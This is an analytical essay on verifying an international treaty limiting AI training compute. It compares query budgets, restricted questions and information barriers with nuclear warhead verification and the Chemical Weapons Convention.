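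This rule suits a treaty because both governments could work out in advance which questions the device would refuse. But the device would also refuse many questions whose true answers were harmless. If the treaty's ceiling were 3 × 10²⁵, the device would refuse the most important question, so the parties would have to exempt it. The rule also ignores anything the verifier knows from spies or satellites, and it fails if allied verifiers have separate query histories.

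### What a cap costs an honest verifier

A cap also limits the verifier's ability to catch cheating. Cankaya gives the standard formula for random checks. If a fraction *p* of the records contain violations, *n* checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Random checks | Chance of finding a 1% violation rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 4% |
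| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

With a cap of 40 checks, a prover who violated the treaty in 1% of its records would escape detection two times out of three. These figures assume that a check always detects a violation in the record it examines. If checks detected only half of these violations, the verifier would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

The device could combine many checks into one verdict by picking 300 records at random and reporting a pass only if all of them complied. Each verdict would still carry at most one bit, and 40 verdicts would cover 12,000 records. But if the device wrongly flagged one compliant record in 1,000, a batch of 300 compliant records would fail 26% of the time. The verifier would then need up to nine more questions to find the flagged record by repeatedly halving the batch.

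### Counting questions or counting information

Under a cap on questions, every verdict counts as one full bit, but most routine verdicts carry far less information. If a check passes 99.9% of the time, its verdict carries an average of 0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.011 bits. On average, 300 such checks would release about 3.4 bits, and a budget of 80 bits would cover about 7,000 checks.

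However, counting each question as 0.011 bits is safe only if the treaty prevents the verifier from choosing the question, because a spy could learn 7,000 bits from 7,000 well-chosen questions.

The device could instead decide how many bits to deduct from the budget after each verdict. It would deduct log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits, for a pass and log₂(1/0.001), or about 10 bits, for a fail. It would stop answering when the remaining budget could not cover another fail. Under this rule, an 80-bit budget allows at most 2⁸⁰ different sequences of verdicts, whatever the verifier asks. The verifier could ask about 48,500 questions if every check passed, while eight fails would use up the budget.

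This is a more flexible version of the budget for fails described earlier, and it would allow thousands of routine checks. Like that budget, it protects short secrets poorly, because the verifier could finish a seven-question search for a run's band even if every answer were a fail.

### Cheating after the budget is spent

A prover that can count the questions knows when the verifier has none left. If a verifier has 40 questions a year and uses the last in September, the prover could begin a forbidden run in October. It might also make the verifier run out sooner by staging harmless events that look suspicious. If the verifier used four questions on each, ten such events would use up the year's budget.

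If the prover has to commit to its records as it works, it gains less by waiting for the verifier to run out of questions, because a question next January can cover what happened last October. An annual allowance therefore only delays detection, though a three-month delay could matter if the run produced a dangerous model. Under a lifetime cap, there might be no next question, so the verifier would always have to keep some in reserve, and these would deter cheating only while they remained unused.

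New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage facilities. By March 2020, just over nine years into the treaty, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections between them. Nine years of full quotas would be 324. A prover should probably expect a verifier to use its full budget.

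The quota was too small to catch rare violations by sampling alone. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one deployed missile and count its warheads. Ten such counts on randomly chosen missiles would have a 94% chance of exposing cheating if it affected a quarter of all missiles, but only a 10% chance if it affected 1%. So few checks were enough for the treaty because each side also had satellites, regular exchanges of data, and notifications when weapons moved. A verifier of AI training would have much less supporting evidence, since satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

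A quota is also useful only while the other side lets inspectors in. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

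## Taking the choice of question away from the verifier

Under a budget, the verifier can still choose the questions that will teach it the most. The parties could instead restrict which questions it can ask, so that how often it asks hardly matters.

Suppose a treaty allows the verifier to ask only whether a run stayed under the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. Runs of 2 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations both pass. If the prover is honest, the verifier can predict the verdict, and after asking a thousand times it still knows only that the run complied. But if the verifier can lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵, the smaller run passes and the larger one fails. Both runs obeyed the treaty, so the verdict now reveals something about the size of a legal run.

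A question is safe to repeat if it would have the same answer for every compliant prover. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, state this formally for inspections that may be noisy. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is what the inspector observes, *Y* must have the same probability distribution for every *X* that satisfies the rule. When all the permitted questions meet this condition, choosing among them adaptively doesn't help a spy, who could have simulated all the answers without an inspection.

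Some innocent-looking questions fail the test. For example, asking whether a cluster ran reinforcement learning distinguishes between compliant provers if reinforcement learning is legal. A question can also fail because of classifier errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 100 biology workloads but only one in 10,000 other workloads. A prover's rate of false alarms would then show roughly how much biology it does, even though the rule never changed.

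### Go/no-go boxes for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that measures the classified object and shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light.

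Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe a barrier known as TRIS, built at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. It compares an object's gamma rays with a stored template from a reference object:

1. A "red" processor records the gamma rays and reduces them to 17 numbers, one for each band of energy.
2. It checks the template's digital signature, then calculates how much the two sets of numbers differ, allowing for chance and for normal variation between warheads.
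3. If the result, a standard statistic called reduced chi-square, is below 4, the object matches.
4. The red processor sends a whole-number code to a "black" processor on the other side of a steel plate, which displays the fixed message for that code.

Once the measurement begins, only such codes cross the plate in either direction. The inspector can ask for another measurement but can't change the limit of 4. An inspector who could lower it step by step might learn how much the plutonium varies from one warhead to the next. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) shows that Sandia has kept this split design through the system's third generation.

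Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET, from the early 1990s, gives a simple go/no-go result and has an early form of co-signing. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) explains that one memory card holds the program and a second, supplied by the inspecting side, holds check data for every word of the program. The processor compares the two as it runs and halts at the first mismatch. Russian experts who reviewed the design recommended starting the measurement with a single key press, which would leave the operator very little to vary. CIVET has checked warheads and their components in US exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*.

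Such a box protects the host only if it answers the agreed question. Philippe and colleagues warn that a dishonest inspector could supply a box that uses its passes and fails to "output an answer to another question". They propose that the host run the inspection and commit to the results before releasing them. The host then takes ownership of the box, tests it as much as it likes, even if that destroys it, and releases the results once satisfied. That may be practical for a portable detector, but a device that checks a data centre for years would be much harder to replace after every inspection.

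### A comparison that gives a flat result

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. The inspector sees the whole measurement result, but it always looks the same if the host is honest.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version. They fired neutrons through an object at detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Suppose the beam would produce 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 500 behind a certain part of a genuine warhead. The inspection would go as follows:

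1. In private, the host exposes that detector to neutrons until it contains 700 bubbles. It preloads the other detectors in the same way, each with its own number.
2. The host prepares one such set of detectors for every warhead, including a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because it came from a deployed missile.
3. The inspector picks an angle and a beam energy from an agreed list, then decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
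4. A genuine warhead adds 500 bubbles to the 700, and every other detector also ends up with about 1,200, give or take 35 or so by chance.

The inspector could have predicted this flat picture, so it reveals nothing about the design. The random pairing stops the host from matching a fake warhead with detectors prepared for a fake. According to the 2015 paper's calculation, if one of 25 warheads is fake, a host with 26 sets of detectors has a 96% chance of being caught.

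Philippe and colleagues tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes. A matching arrangement gave a flat result. They could clearly tell when someone had swapped the pattern from left to right, or had added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, since chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time.

The inspector in this scheme still chooses the angle, the energy and the pairing, but none of these choices changes an honest host's result. A treaty on AI chips could likewise leave the verifier only the choices that cannot change a compliant prover's verdict. For example, the verifier could safely pick which part of a single run to compare with the ceiling, because every part of a compliant run passes.

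The protection fails when the object doesn't match. If it lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles instead of 500, the detector shows 1,300, and the excesses and shortfalls across the picture show where the two objects differ. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues) considers an extreme case in which the beam never comes on. The detector still contains its original 700 bubbles, and the inspector can subtract them from 1,200 to get the warhead's secret figure of 500.

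That makes the equipment awkward to test. An inspector would reasonably want to see it reject a fake, but an inspector who knew how many bubbles the fake should add could work out the preload in the same way. Marleau and colleagues add that a slight misalignment could leak information over many measurements even if each one looked flat. They suggest removing the picture by mixing the detectors' contents before counting them. The host could also check each result before releasing it, but the inspector's random pairing would be much less useful if the host could withhold results it disliked.

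Philippe and colleagues see the leakage as a possible deterrent, since a host that cheats may expose its own design. But an honest host that misaligns a detector could expose its design too. A one-bit verdict would leak much less at that point, though the investigation after a failed check could leak much more.

### What a zero-knowledge proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya hopes that cryptographic proofs of this kind could eventually replace the auditing machines in the MIRI design, so that none of the verifier's hardware would need to handle the prover's secrets. These proofs are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

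Even with faster proofs, a verifier could still narrow down the size of a run by choosing which thresholds to ask about. Suppose it asks for a proof that a run used fewer than 3.16 × 10²⁵ operations, then for a proof that it used fewer than 1.78 × 10²⁶. If the run used 6 × 10²⁵, an honest prover can supply only the second proof, and the verifier learns as much from the missing one as it would from a fail. Seven requests would place the run in one of 128 bands, even though each proof revealed nothing beyond the truth of its own statement.

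Marleau and colleagues give an example from cryptography in which the protocol must not let the verifier choose the question. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows the factors of a large number. She could offer to find square roots for him in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by that number, which is easy for anyone who knows the factors.

Letting Bob choose the numbers would be a mistake, because he could use Alice's answers to factor the large number. If the large number were 35, he could square 4 and ask for a root of 16. Alice might reply with 11, because 11² is 121, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 35. Bob then subtracts 4 from 11 and gets 7, a factor of 35. In the safe protocol, Alice first multiplies Bob's number by a random square that she picks. Bob may ask for a root of either the random square or the product, but not both, so he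 never gets a root of the number he chose.

### Which choices each restriction removes

The parties could restrict a verifier's questions in several ways, each of which controls different parts of a query:

| Restriction | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written into the treaty | Rule and threshold | Records and time, unless the treaty fixes them too |
| Programs signed by both sides | Rule, and any threshold inside the program | Records, time, and any values the program accepts as input |
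| Prover's approval of each question | Nothing in advance | Every part, if the prover agrees |
| Several parties' approval of parameter changes | Rule | Threshold within its range, if enough parties agree |
| Random selection of records | Records, and usually their dates | Rule, threshold, and when to ask |

Signatures are relatively easy to enforce. Cankaya points out that a very simple chip can check that both sides have signed a program, even if the program is complex. The inputs need just as much care, because a signed program that reads its threshold from the verifier's request would still let the verifier run a binary search.

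The prover would have more control if it approved questions one at a time, as Rowstron suggests. But it would have to consider what each answer might reveal when combined with all the earlier ones. Its refusals could also leak information unless it decided without consulting its records, as in simulatable auditing.

When several states must approve a change, the voting rule determines who is at risk. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that under flexHEG's unanimous rule, the most risk-tolerant approver decides how cautious the system is, and adding approvers slows it down. A supermajority could act faster, but it could also single out one state, for example by restricting a type of chip that mainly that state uses. It could likewise approve an intrusive question aimed at one state.

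Random selection needs a procedure that neither side controls. In Cankaya's design the verifier issues the challenges, so the prover would want evidence that they really are random. With 1,000 records numbered from 0 to 999, the two sides could pick one like this:

1. The prover chooses a secret number, such as 731, and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
2. The verifier announces its own number, such as 512.
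3. The prover reveals 731, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.
4. They add the numbers to get 1,243 and drop the thousands, which selects record 243.

If either side picks its number at random, the result is random. But the prover learns the result first and might refuse to reveal its number if record 243 would incriminate it, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed check. TRIS similarly creates the secret key for signing its templates from random numbers supplied by both the host and the inspector.

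Random selection doesn't protect the prover if the verifier can choose the rule. A verifier that asked whether each of 300 random workloads involved reinforcement learning would get a good estimate of the share of the prover's workloads that do. The safest arrangement would combine randomly selected records with a jointly signed program that accepts no inputs and runs on a fixed schedule.

### What fixed questions miss

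A prover that wants to cheat can prepare for a question it knows in advance. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston raise this objection to tests that check warheads against fixed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Once the parties set those limits, the host knows exactly how much material it can remove without detection. Similarly, a prover that knows the compute ceiling on AI chips could plan several runs just under it. If it had a copy of the screening program, it could also test disguised workloads in private until one passed.

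Fixed questions may also test the wrong thing. Marleau and colleagues note that, without a trusted reference, an inspector could find that all the "warheads" in a collection match one another even though they are empty containers. Similarly, a prover could pass every check on its total computation while training a model that the treaty's drafters would have banned if they had thought of it. Cankaya doubts that checks on totals are enough.

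The MIRI design proposes running new programs on old records, which would help deter cheating. But this restores the verifier's freedom to choose its questions, which fixed questions remove, and lets the verifier use that freedom on records the prover can no longer change.

The parties could keep much of the deterrence by distinguishing new detectors from new rules. Suppose a treaty bans certain training data from 2027, and in 2029 someone writes a better program for recognising it. An honest prover's 2027 records should pass the new program too, so running it reveals little apart from any false alarms. But suppose the parties ban a training method in 2029 that was legal in 2027. Checking the 2027 records for it would reveal which provers had used it, although all of them had complied with the rules at the time. A treaty could allow the verifier to recheck old records only against the rules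 in force when the prover made them, but experts would still have to read each new program to make sure it checked only for violations of those rules.

A veto also lets a guilty prover refuse to sign the program that would expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that the prover is hiding one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would deter false excuses, but it would also pressure an honest prover to accept an intrusive question.

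Baker and colleagues also describe sources of evidence that don't depend on the list of permitted questions, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These might reveal a new kind of violation before any program could check for it, and the parties could then negotiate a suitable question. Such evidence would make it harder for the prover to justify vetoing the question.

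### Changing the questions without reopening the search

One safeguard is to require several months' notice of any new question and to apply the question only to records made after the notice period ends. A verifier could then no longer adjust a threshold and ask again about the same run. But a prover would have time to finish or disguise work that the new question would catch, so an urgent danger might need an exception.

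Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, as protection against abusive rules. It would also keep the answers about old records predictable. A run that complied with a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would also comply with a ceiling of 2 × 10²⁶, so checking it again would reveal nothing. But they point out that a treaty may need to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger emerges.

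Auditor in a box has an appeals process for wrong verdicts. A flagged party gets a limited time to supply missing context or propose another question whose answer would clear it. The box evaluates the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so the verifier can't use the appeal to widen its investigation.

A public append-only ledger records rejected queries as well as successful and failed appeals. Each accepted appeal has a summary of a few words, such as a note that someone corrected a misspelled name. An honest prover's entries should show an occasional correction, while a prover that keeps editing its evidence until something passes would accumulate many failures. Rejected queries could expose a verifier that kept testing the limits of the agreement. The entries would have to be vague enough not to reveal secrets.

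An appeal can clear the prover of a false accusation, but it can't undo a leak of information. For example, a classifier might be rigged to raise a false alarm whenever a laboratory used a certain training technique. The laboratory would win its appeal, but the verifier would already know that it had used the technique. Using five classifiers from different suppliers and releasing only the majority verdict would make this harder, because three of them would have to be rigged in the same way.

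Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. It must do so within 12 hours, by a vote of three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41), and neither of the two states involved may take part in the decision. An inspection therefore goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas under flexHEG's unanimous rule a single approver can block a new question.

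Once the inspectors arrive, the inspected state can also protect itself by covering sensitive equipment, logging off its computers, and asking inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of chemicals relevant to the convention. The challenging state chooses where and when to look, but has much less control over what the tests can reveal. An AI treaty could similarly let a verifier name a suspicious cluster at short notice, while the device ran only programs that both sides had signed.

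No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the voting rule went untested in practice. A challenge inspection is a serious diplomatic step, and a state that demanded one without good reason would risk embarrassment. Automated queries, by contrast, could take little effort and run into the thousands each day, too many for a council to vote on. A council would be better suited to reviewing proposed additions to the list of permitted questions.
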